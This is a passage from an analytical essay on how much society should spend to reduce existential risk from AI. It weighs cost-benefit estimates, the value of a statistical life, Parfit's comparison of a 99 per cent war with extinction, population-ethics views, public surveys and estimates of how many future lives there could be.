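Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, admires the paper but questions most of its inputs. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2023), he doubts the comparison with Covid-19. (The year on his slides must be a mistake, since the paper dates from 2025.) The pandemic killed identifiable people, and the cost of responding to it was reasonably clear. The danger from AI is more speculative, and what the money would buy is less clear. He suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable, and the US spends only about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on it.

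He also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies build the technology. Total investment in AI was about 1 per cent of US GDP when he wrote. Under Jones's baseline, society would spend around sixteen times that amount on making AI safe, and it is hard to see how researchers could use it all.

The probabilities come from surveys, and Lashkari lists several reasons to distrust them, including how the questions were framed and the views of the people who ran them. When nobody knows the probabilities, one cautious rule is to choose the option that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. Whether this rule favours more spending depends on what the worst case is. If it is a high risk that money cannot reduce, the rule would favour spending nothing.

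One of his questions, whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, also applies to V × N. When people decide how much to pay for a car with better brakes, they assume the world will carry on if they die in a crash. Their children would inherit the house, and somebody would finish their work. Extinction would take that away too, so V may understate the loss from each death. On the other hand, extinction would leave nobody to grieve. The first difference seems to matter more, so in this respect V × N is more likely to be too low than too high.

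### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A government can conclude that it spends too little on preventing catastrophes without accepting Jones's baseline. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for roads and pollution. They argue that the US should do far more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They add that a policy based on the enormous value of future lives could require sacrifices that voters would never accept.

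They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity goes extinct. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI as possible causes. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk at 17 per cent or more over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

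They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, and work on AI safety. They assume that these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- Fewer than 9 billion people will be alive, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. The measures therefore lower each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points.
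- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

Counting only Americans who are already alive, the benefit is still about $517 billion, well above the $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley think these assumptions are too cautious. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

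The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by imagining a very large number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is plausible, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement. The measures would still break even if they reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points.

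AI safety accounts for no more than $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. The package could therefore pass the test even if the AI work achieved nothing. But at $10 billion, the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

The calculation counts only Americans, leaving out about 96 per cent of the people alive, so it has the public-goods problem that Leigh describes. Shulman and Thornley point out that a group of countries could justify measures too expensive for any one of them, such as a $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

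### Small risks and certain death

Economists measure V from small risks. In *The value of a statistical life*, Kniesner and Viscusi (2019) call it the "local tradeoff rate" between money and the risk of death, meaning that it holds for small changes from the risks people already face. Shulman and Thornley apply V to a change this small, since each American's risk would fall by only about 5 in 10,000. Multiplying V by the number of people alive is more questionable.

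If the amount people would pay rose in proportion to the risk, someone with a V of $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, $1 million to avoid a 10 per cent risk and $10 million to avoid certain death. But most people do not have $1 million and, like Anthropic's founders, they cannot pay more than they have.

The same is true of humanity as a whole. Average world income is about $14,500 a year. At a 3 per cent discount rate, Kearsley counts the 40.7 years that a 40-year-old American can expect to live as 23.1 years. On that basis, the average person's future income is worth about $335,000, and everyone's together about $2.8 quadrillion. If we ignore savings and economic growth, people could pay no more than that total to prevent certain extinction. Even the OECD's world figure gives a total eight times as large.

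Extinction could cost more than $2.8 quadrillion, because people can lose more than they can pay for. We could instead ask how much compensation they would accept for certain death, but most would refuse any sum, which would make S infinite. Neither $2.8 quadrillion nor infinity is of much use as an estimate.

V × N is better thought of as a rate. If everyone would pay $10 to lower the probability of extinction by one in a million, they would pay $83 billion in total. Dividing that by one in a million gives $83 quadrillion. This is the right rate for judging a safety measure that lowers the risk slightly, even though nobody could ever collect $83 quadrillion.

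For larger risks, we need to account for people becoming poorer as they pay. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, whom Jones cites, do this by measuring willingness to pay as a percentage of consumption, which can never exceed 100 per cent. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), they use V to convert the death of part of the population into the drop in consumption that would reduce welfare by the same amount. They can then compare disasters that kill people with disasters that only make them poorer, and analyse those that do both. They find that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10 per cent or more of annual consumption.

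A simple example shows why this matters. A life worth $10 million over 30 years is worth about $333,000 a year, or six times average American consumption. Scaling up in proportion, someone would give up 6 per cent of their consumption to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, 60 per cent to avoid a 10 per cent risk, and an impossible 600 per cent to avoid certain death. But each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. With the utility function that Jones uses, the share of consumption they would give up to avoid a risk p is:

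6p / (1 + 6p)

This comes to 5.7 per cent for a 1 per cent risk, 37.5 per cent for a 10 per cent risk and 86 per cent for certain death. Simple multiplication is therefore nearly right for a 1 per cent risk, as long as people can pay over many years, but badly wrong for a 10 per cent risk, the bottom of Dario Amodei's range.

Martin and Pindyck found in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that even if each of several catastrophes would be worth preventing on its own, preventing all of them may not be, because paying to prevent one leaves less money for the others. So separate estimates of what people would pay to avoid extinction from AI, nuclear war and pandemics cannot be added together.

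Andrew Leigh accepts much of this criticism in the lecture that the Australian Treasury published. He says the standard tools of economics suit marginal changes and risks that markets can price, but are harder to use when nobody knows the probabilities. He would still keep cost-benefit analysis, because without it we would have no disciplined way to think about the size of the loss. Keeping it seems right for small changes in risk, where the method works reasonably well.

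### Rich and poor lives

A more serious moral objection is that V rises with income, so poor people's deaths count for less. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimate that V averages $107,000 in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones, so one death in a rich country counts as much as about 60 in a poor one. Their estimates for individual countries range from $45,000 to $18.3 million. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* reports a narrower gap, from about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries together to between $7.1 million and $8.5 million for richer groups.

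The estimates for poor countries are also much less reliable. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, note that economists know less about what people there would pay, so analysts often adjust figures from richer countries. The result depends on how quickly they assume V falls as income falls. US regulators had typically assumed that a 1 per cent change in income changes V by 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, found good support for this range within the US but wrote that its results "appear nonsensical" for much poorer populations.

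Suppose V is $10 million in the US, where income per person is $85,000, and we want to estimate V for a country where income per person is $1,000. If V changes by 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent change in income, the estimate is about $1.1 million, or more than a thousand years' income. If V changes by 1 per cent, as the OECD recommends, the estimate is about $118,000. The OECD also suggests testing 1.5 per cent for poorer countries, which gives about $13,000.

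Economists usually defend placing a lower value on lives in poorer countries by saying that this respects people's own priorities. If the government of a poor country spent as much on road safety as its citizens would want if they had American incomes, it would have to take the money from food, schools or clinics that they need more. This argument is good when the people who benefit also pay, but it applies poorly to AI developers, who would pay for most of their own precautions. The death of a farmer in Malawi is no less of a loss just because she cannot afford to pay Anthropic to be careful.

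One reply is to give everyone's life the same value. The OECD prefers separate values for each country, but says that a single value may be appropriate for policies that affect several countries, such as climate policies. Because extinction would kill everyone, using a single value would change the total only if it differed from the average of the unequal values across all people.

There is a good case for valuing every life at about $10 million, which gives a total of $83 quadrillion. An ordinary Anthropic employee's private loss includes the employee's own life, valued at around $10 million. If we used the OECD's $2.7 million for everyone else, we would be counting the employee's life as worth nearly four of theirs when we compared the social cost with the private loss. But the $22 quadrillion total, which uses the OECD figure, is a better guide to what the world's people would pay for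 a small reduction in the risk.

### Counting lives or years instead of dollars

Another reply is to count deaths instead of dollars. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people, and a developer who caused it would be one of them. Counting deaths treats everyone equally and needs no estimate of V. But developers also stand to gain or lose money, and we cannot work out from deaths alone how much profit would justify a given risk.

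Counting the years of life lost takes account of age, because a child who dies loses more years than a pensioner. Poor countries have younger populations on average, so this method tends to give them more weight, whereas values based on income give them less. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that an average American has about 44 years left. If the same were true worldwide, people alive today would lose about 370 billion years of life in an extinction.

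Converting those years into dollars brings back the disagreement about V. Kearsley's value of $611,000 a year is $14.1 million divided by 23.1 discounted years, so multiplying it by the same number of years only returns the $14.1 million. Health economists have often used a much lower threshold of $50,000 for a year of life in good health. Shulman and Thornley note that this threshold has no particular moral basis and that inflation and growth since the 1990s would bring it to over $100,000. At $100,000 a year, extinction would cost people alive today about $37 quadrillion, and at $50,000 it would cost them about $18 quadrillion, or roughly 150 years of world output.

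## Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 per cent and one that kills everyone

If only the people alive today count, a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of them would be almost as bad as extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that most people see it this way and that they are badly mistaken, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. The social cost S depends mostly on whether he was right.

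### The passage in *Reasons and Persons*

Parfit (1984) makes the comparison on the last two pages of the main text of *Reasons and Persons*, a long book about rationality, personal identity and our duties to future people. He describes three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Hardly anyone would dispute that a war that kills 99 per cent of people is worse than peace, or that a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He expected most people to say the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed that the difference between that war and extinction is "very much greater".

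The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors rebuilt, nearly all of human history could still lie ahead of them. Parfit compares that possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has gone by. (Five thousand years out of a billion would be 0.4 seconds.)

Parfit thought two groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total amount of happiness, would mind losing all the happiness that later people would have had. For this reason, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had called the destruction of mankind the greatest conceivable crime. The other group cares much more about science, art and progress towards a just world than about total happiness. They think the highest achievements matter most and are still to come. Parfit's favourite example was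 his own subject, non-religious ethics. By his reckoning, many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960, so a war that killed everyone in 1984 would have ended it after one generation.

Happiness fits better than achievement into the term wF, the number of future lives prevented multiplied by the weight on each. Twice as many happy people means roughly twice as much happiness, but a theorem needs proving only once, however many people live afterwards. The argument from achievement also relies on a forecast of what future people would achieve, so someone who suspects that the best music has already been written would see less loss in extinction on this ground than Parfit did.

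### How long the future has to be

Let R be the number of future lives that the 99 per cent war would prevent, because the population would take time to recover. Measured in deaths of present people, the two losses are:

Cost of the 99 per cent war = 0.99N + wR

Extra cost of extinction = 0.01N + w(F − R)

If w is zero, the 99 per cent war costs 8.2 billion lives and extinction adds only 83 million, a ratio of 99 to 1. Parfit is right if the extra cost of extinction is the larger of the two, which requires:

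w(F − 2R) > 0.98N

Suppose each future life counts as much as a present one, so w is 1, and the survivors recover so quickly that R is close to zero. F then has to exceed 0.98N, or about 8.1 billion lives. At 130 million births a year, that many people would be born in a little over 62 years, and Parfit's billion years is about 16 million times as long.

R would not really be close to zero. Suppose births fell by 99 per cent and then climbed back to 130 million a year in a straight line. The longer the recovery took, the more births the war would prevent:

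| Time for births to recover | Future lives the war prevents (R) | F must exceed | Years of births at today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 | 8.1 billion | 63 |
| 100 years | 6.4 billion | 21 billion | 162 |
| 200 years | 12.9 billion | 34 billion | 261 |
| 500 years | 32 billion | 72 billion | 558 |
| 1,000 years | 64 billion | 137 billion | 1,053 |

The future has to last about 63 years plus the length of the recovery. That requirement is still easy to meet, because even a one-in-a-million chance of humanity lasting a billion years would by itself add 1,000 years of births to F.

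### If the survivors might not recover

A more serious problem is that the survivors might die out. There would be 83 million of them, about as many as live in Germany, but they would be scattered across a ruined world. Let q be the probability that they recover, and suppose that otherwise humanity ends soon afterwards. The 99 per cent war then carries its own risk of extinction, so it costs more, and killing the last 1 per cent adds less. The condition becomes:

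w[(2q − 1)F − 2qR] > 0.98N

If q is one half or less, the left-hand side is zero or negative. The 99 per cent war is then the bigger loss, however many people might have lived later, because it destroys at least half of the expected future.

F has to exceed 301 years of births if the survivors have a 90 per cent chance of a 200-year recovery, and 907 years if they have a 60 per cent chance. The extra cost of extinction is also limited relative to the cost of the 99 per cent war. As F becomes very large, the ratio of the two approaches q/(1 − q), which is 9 if the chance of recovery is 90 per cent and 99 if it is 99 per cent. Parfit's "very much greater" therefore requires high confidence that the survivors would recover, as well as a long future, and he doesn't argue for that confidence in the passage. It may be harder to justify for AI than for nuclear war, because a war ends, whereas an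 AI system that had killed 99 per cent of people might still be running.

### The total view

The arithmetic doesn't settle how much a future life should count. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts the possible answers into three groups. Roughly, "equivalence" views hold that extinction is no worse than the deaths and suffering it involves (w = 0), "further-loss" views that losing the future makes it worse still (w > 0), and "pro-extinctionist" views that it would be better if humanity came to an end (w < 0).

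The total view gives a positive w, usually close to 1, though it could be higher. An average person alive today might have 44 years left, while someone not yet born could expect more than 70, so if each year is equally good, preventing a life loses more well-being than ending one. But w would be negative if future people's lives contained more suffering than happiness. A full version of the total view would also include animals. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Andrew Leigh cites an argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, in which case the best thing about human survival for them might be that people could one day help them.

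The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If more well-being is always better, then for any large population of very happy people, some far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit found this very hard to accept. Similarly, he thought that fifty wonderful years would be better for him than any number of years barely worth living.

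A defender of the total view can reply that extinction gives up both quality and quantity, so Parfit's comparison doesn't force a choice between them. Someone could reject the Repugnant Conclusion and still think that billions of good lives are worth having. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, add that every theory of population has some implication that people find objectionable. This reply is a fair defence of a positive w but a weaker one of the total view, because nobody has found a fully satisfying way to let good lives count without limit and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit looked for such a theory, which he called Theory X, and admitted in 1984 that he had failed to find it.

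### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction is not worse for the people it prevents, because they never exist, so w is zero. For the same reason, the lives that a slow recovery prevents do not count, so the 99 per cent war is 99 times as bad as the further step to extinction.

Parfit's main argument against person-affecting views is the Non-Identity Problem. Suppose a country adopts a risky energy policy that causes a disaster several centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the people living there are people who would never have existed under a safer policy. If the disaster's victims had lives worth living until it struck, the policy was worse for none of them, and a strict person-affecting view gives no grounds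 for objecting to it. Parfit found this so unwelcome that he thought it should be concealed, if possible, from people who make decisions about nuclear energy.

We could reasonably say that it does not matter whether there are any future people, but that if there are, it is better for them to be happy, whoever they turn out to be. On this view, the risky policy is wrong, but w is still zero for extinction, because extinction leaves no future people to compare.

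Miserable lives are harder for person-affecting views to deal with. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but pain, so the suffering of possible people seems to count. If their happiness does not, future lives can only count in favour of extinction. Suppose one future life in a hundred were so miserable that preventing it was as good as saving someone alive today. The average w would then be −0.01, and extinction would be an improvement once F exceeded a hundred times N, even after counting 8.3 billion deaths. Hardly anyone who holds such a view wants to accept this. They can avoid it by ignoring future misery as well, but that seems callous.

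### Finneron-Burns on who can object

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns also concludes that preventing future lives is not part of what would make extinction wrong, but she argues from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. In this theory, only individuals can object to a principle, and only because of what it would mean for them, so they cannot object on the grounds that the world would contain less of something valuable.

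Finneron-Burns considers four things that might be wrong with extinction. It would stop people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the two harms to existing people. Someone who is never born bears no burden and so has no complaint, and the end of civilisation is not in itself a loss to any particular person. It seems to follow that if everyone freely chose not to have children, and nobody minded, the resulting extinction would wrong no one.

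An AI system that killed everyone would be a different case. But contractualists compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, and the strongest complaint, early death, is the same in both of Parfit's wars. Her account therefore gives little reason to think that extinction is much worse than the 99 per cent war.

Beard and Kaczmarek object that she treats people as if their only interest were in avoiding burdens, when they also have an interest in receiving benefits. They draw on a paper by Parfit, published after his death in 2017, in which he argued that existing can be good for a person even though it is not better for them than never existing. A person who would have had a good life, and been glad of it, might then have grounds to reject a principle that prevented their birth. Beard and Kaczmarek add that if creating the miserable child would wrong that child, then what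 existence is like for someone can matter morally even when the alternative is that they never exist.

Finneron-Burns raises a difficulty for this in a footnote. Almost anything we do affects who is born, so we are always preventing some possible person from existing. If all these possible people could object, nearly every act could be wrong, depending on how much their objections weighed. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that possible people's claims can weigh less than those of people who exist. They concede that none of this would force a contractualist to give up her position, which seems right. She can say that the miserable child would exist and could complain, whereas the happy one who was never born could not. That is consistent, but it brings back the worry that extinction might be a good way to prevent misery.

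### Weights between zero and one

Many people will find both extremes hard to accept. A natural compromise is that we have strong reasons to care about people who exist and weaker reasons to create more good lives, so w lies between zero and one. Parfit moved towards this view in his last paper. Under his Wide Person-Affecting Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less, and being alive counts as a benefit. Despite its name, the principle is not a person-affecting view in the sense used here. Parfit promised to return to the idea that an act cannot be wrong if it wrongs nobody, but he never did.

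A small w is enough to support Parfit's comparison. If F is a hundred times N, and the survivors are certain to recover in 200 years, the additional loss from extinction is greater than the loss from the 99 per cent war when w is above about 0.01. If humanity were sure to last a billion years at today's birth rate, w could be as low as 1 in 16 million.

The compromise doesn't specify how small w should be. This is a problem because w could be a half or a millionth, and the social cost could differ by a factor of thousands depending on the choice. Beard and Kaczmarek say only that the claims of existing people take "a greater or lesser" degree of priority.

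Discounting the future, as economists often do, also gives distant lives a low weight. Leigh notes that rates of 3 to 5 per cent a year are common. If births continued at 130 million a year for ever and each counted for 5 per cent less for each year of delay, all future people together would count as much as 2.6 billion present ones, or 4.3 billion at a rate of 3 per cent. Both totals are below 8.1 billion, so at these rates the 99 per cent war would always be the greater loss, even if the survivors recovered immediately and humanity lasted for ever. Extinction could be the greater loss only at rates below about 1.6 per cent.

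That would be a strong argument against Parfit if there were a good reason to discount lives this way. Discounting makes sense for money because people can invest it and because it matters less to them as they get richer. Leigh points out that applying a 5 per cent rate to lives makes Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

### Frick on the value of humanity

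Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them painfully and too young. Extinction seems to differ, Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, in that nobody would be left alive after the deaths. One explanation of why this matters is that there would be fewer happy lives, but philosophers have offered others that do not depend on the number of lives.

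Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain humanity. People often think of an endangered species or a great work of art this way. They want the tiger to survive, but not because a world with twice as many tigers would be twice as good.

Frick combines this with the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. He takes one of his arguments for neutrality from the philosopher John Broome. When governments decide whether to make a road safer, they count the people this would save but ignore the descendants those people would have, whose total well-being would be far greater. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore already seems to set w at zero.

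Beard and Kaczmarek suspect that analysts leave out the descendants because they know so little about them. When analysts do know something, as with medical research that would spare future people a disability, they count the benefits. This argument is even stronger for extinction than for road safety, because we know that extinction would leave no descendants, while it is hard to say how many a road safety scheme will add over the centuries. We would still not know how good the lives that extinction prevented would have been.

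Frick's view does not give a value of w. It adds a lump sum, H, to the social cost if humanity ends:

S = V × (N + H)

The 99 per cent war leaves humanity in existence, so H counts only towards the extra loss from extinction. Frick therefore agrees with Parfit if H is more than 0.98N, that is, if the survival of humanity matters more than about 8.1 billion lives. Some people will think it obviously does, while others will find it hard to see how an abstraction could matter more than nearly everyone on Earth. Frick gives no figure for H, but unlike wF, it does not have to be astronomically large just because the future might be very long.

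It is also unclear what has this value. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns doubts that people who value humanity are thinking only of all living humans, and says they seem to have in mind something more like a corporation, which is separate from its members. Frick leaves open what would count as humanity's survival. If humanity means the species, a few thousand farmers would be enough to preserve it. If it means civilisation, or the capacity for science and art, the 99 per cent war might destroy much of it too, and H would have to be split between the two costs. A supporter of Frick can reply that people have good reason to save a forest even if they can't say exactly how many trees it needs. That is enough to justify preventing extinction, but estimating H requires a more precise definition.

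### Scheffler on what the living would lose

Samuel Scheffler thinks that people alive today have more at stake in the future than they realise. In *The Afterlife* (Scheffler, 2012), he asks the reader to imagine living a normal life while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own. In another case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile and humanity is slowly dying out.

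In Samuel Scheffler's thought experiment, everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early, yet he expects many people would lose heart. There would be little point in searching for a cancer cure that would take fifty years, or in making buildings safe from earthquakes. Even music and good food might give less pleasure. If he is right, much of what people value in their own lives depends on strangers being born in the future.

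Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, sorts our reasons for wanting humanity to continue into reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity, all of which come from attachments we already have. In a review of the book, Hilary Greaves explains that Scheffler is dissatisfied with the broadly utilitarian account because it treats concern for the future as a matter of moral duty and sympathy, which he thinks leaves out most of the reasons people care.

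Some of the loss he describes falls on present people, so part of it should be counted with N. Suppose that losing the human future would cost each person a fraction a of what they lose by dying. The 99 per cent war would largely spare them this, because others would carry on. Extinction would then add 0.01N + aN to the cost of the war, and Parfit would be right only if a were greater than 0.98. Losing the future of one's projects would have to be about as bad as losing one's life, which seems too much. A value of 0.1 or 0.2 is easier to believe. It would raise the cost of extinction by 10 or 20 per cent, and the step from peace to the 99 per cent war would still be a greater loss than the step from that war to extinction.

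Scheffler would probably resist this calculation, because he is describing reasons to want humanity to survive, and a person can have a reason to want something that does nothing for their own well-being. Parents want their children to be happy after they die, and not because it will improve their own lives. But if no one alive would lose that part of the value, it needs a separate term, like Frick's H, and it is just as hard to measure.

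Critics have also pointed out that people in a dying world might find enough other things worth doing. This objection matters less if extinction comes without warning, because nobody has time to despair or adapt. Toby Handfield, in a paper for the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, agrees that the main reasons to prolong the species come from particular attachments, but he means the attachments of the final few generations. He thinks that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species. Humanity has to end at some point, so some generation will face the loss that Scheffler describes whatever we do. This weakens the case for treating extinction as an infinite loss, though it doesn't show that extinction now would be no worse than extinction later.

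### What the public thinks

Parfit guessed what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber put his question to members of the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They wrote "catastrophe" instead of "nuclear war", and changed 99 per cent to 80 per cent to make recovery more believable. The lower figure also makes it easier to agree with Parfit. If the population recovered immediately and future lives counted fully, 38 years of births would be enough to make the difference between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying greater than the difference between 80 per cent dying and no one dying.

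Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. Of 257 British participants who saw the plain version, 213 gave that ranking, and only 50 of them, or 23 per cent, thought the difference between 80 per cent dying and extinction was greater.

Other participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth promised a very long future without war, crime or depression unless humanity went extinct. The researchers repeated the whole experiment in the United States, and the plain and utopian versions with Oxford students and with people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The percentages are for participants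 who gave the expected ranking:

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people respectively. In the US, the difference between the plain and sterility versions was not quite statistically significant.

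Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the future. The reminder to think about the long term seems to support this, since it doubled the share who agreed with Parfit in both countries. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed after it. The sterility version also fits the explanation poorly, because it involves no deaths and most people still thought that the first 80 per cent mattered more. Perhaps they were thinking of the grief of people who wanted children.

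Besides describing a better future, the utopian version stated that humanity would recover from the 80 per cent catastrophe, whereas the reminder stated only that it could. The formula with q shows that recovery matters a great deal to the comparison, so some of the jump from 50 to 77 per cent may come from the assurance of recovery. If the participants who still disagreed imagined a quick recovery and a future containing at least a hundred times as many people as are alive today, their answer implies a w below about 0.006.

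In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78 per cent said extinction would be bad. People asked whether a new happy person makes the world better gave an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. The public seems about as unsure of w as philosophers are.

In later surveys, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how bad extinction would be and how much priority it deserves, rather than repeating the three-outcome question. They report in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that 66 to 69 per cent of Americans in two samples, and 70 per cent of a Chinese sample, thought extinction within a century would be bad. Between 6 and 9 per cent thought it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The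 first of these is close to Parfit's point about science and art.

The median American thought the world should spend 11 per cent of its income on reducing the risk of extinction, more than the 8.1 per cent average in Jones's simulations. But Americans ranked this sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent but said it would have to be 30 per cent for preventing extinction to become the top priority.

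Coleman and colleagues tried to change this. They first asked some participants to consider a risk to a city of a million people, which made the much larger scale of extinction easier to see. The median probability at which extinction would become the top priority fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but participants gave extinction no more priority over other issues than before. A short course in expected value did not help either. People's priorities may not depend much on such calculations.

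A survey cannot settle how much future lives should count. Still, V is based on what ordinary people will pay for safety, so it would be a little odd to defer to them on the value of their own lives and ignore them completely on w. But their answers vary so much with the wording of the question that they don't give a single value for w.

### What developers would lose in each case

Someone who works for an AI developer would almost certainly die in a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people, so their private loss from extinction is only about 1 per cent greater. The company's loss is the same in both cases, because its shares would be worthless. Yet if F is a hundred times N, w is 1 and the survivors would recover in 200 years, the social cost of extinction is about 40 times that of the 99 per cent catastrophe. If w is 0.01, the social cost of extinction is about twice as large.

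This affects which precautions are worth paying for. If a network of shelters turned a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction into the same chance of a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people, it would raise each living person's chance of survival by 1 in 100,000. An employee with a P of $10 million should be willing to pay $100 for the shelters, and a founder with a P of $20 billion to $200 billion should be willing to pay between $200,000 and $2 million. A company that considered only its market value would pay nothing.

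If we count only present people and value each life at $10 million, the shelters are worth $830 billion to the world. If F is a hundred times N and recovery still takes 200 years, they are worth about $83 trillion at w = 0.01 and $8.2 quadrillion at w = 1, but no one's private loss includes any of that increase.

Developers have a somewhat larger stake under Scheffler's argument, since many of them hope their work will matter for centuries. If losing that hope were a fifth as bad as dying, the employee would pay $2,100 for the shelters instead of $100.

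## How many future lives extinction would prevent

Parfit's comparison needs only a rough idea of F, the expected number of future lives. The social cost needs an actual number, and published estimates run from about 20 billion to 10^54, which is a 1 followed by 54 zeros. They all use much the same formula:

F = (population at a time ÷ length of a life) × duration

If 10 billion people each live for 100 years, a steady population needs 100 million births a year, or 10 billion a century. If that continues for a thousand centuries, F, the number of future lives extinction would prevent, is 10 trillion. The estimates of F differ so much because they are based on different assumptions about how long humanity would last and whether it would ever leave Earth.

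### A stable population on Earth

The modest case comes from Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, a report for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. He assumes that the population stays at about 11 billion, the level the United Nations expected for 2100, and that humanity lasts another million years. At 11 billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries, F is 110 trillion, which he rounds to 100 trillion (10^14), about a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived. He implicitly assumes that people live to 100, but using today's 130 million births a year instead would give a similar F of 130 trillion.

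The million years is Toby Ord's estimate of how long humanity would last if only natural disasters threatened it. Mammal species typically last between 1 and 10 million years, and our extinct relatives lasted about a million. Our own species is around 200,000 years old. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 in 87,000 a year, humans would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is probably lower. A duration of 87,000 years would give an F of about 10 trillion.

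Humans are unusual mammals. We live on every continent and can track asteroids, but we also build nuclear weapons. Newberry argues that these differences do not cancel out, because human folly can at most cut the million years to zero, whereas good protection could add hundreds of millions of years. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) calculate that a 50 per cent chance of no future people only halves F, but a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred.

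This is correct because F is an average over possible futures. Averaging also means F can be far larger than the number of people who will probably live.

Some estimates for Earth alone are higher still. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years, roughly as long as it stays habitable. That gives 10^16 lives, a hundred times Newberry's figure, even though it assumes less than a tenth of the population. Bostrom called this estimate conservative, but Thorstad (2023) disagrees in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, because humanity may well die out much sooner and its population could fall below a billion.

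### Space settlement and digital minds

Neither Earth's size nor its remaining lifetime limits F if people settle other planets. Ord writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that our descendants could survive at least a thousand times as long again by moving to newer or longer-lived stars.

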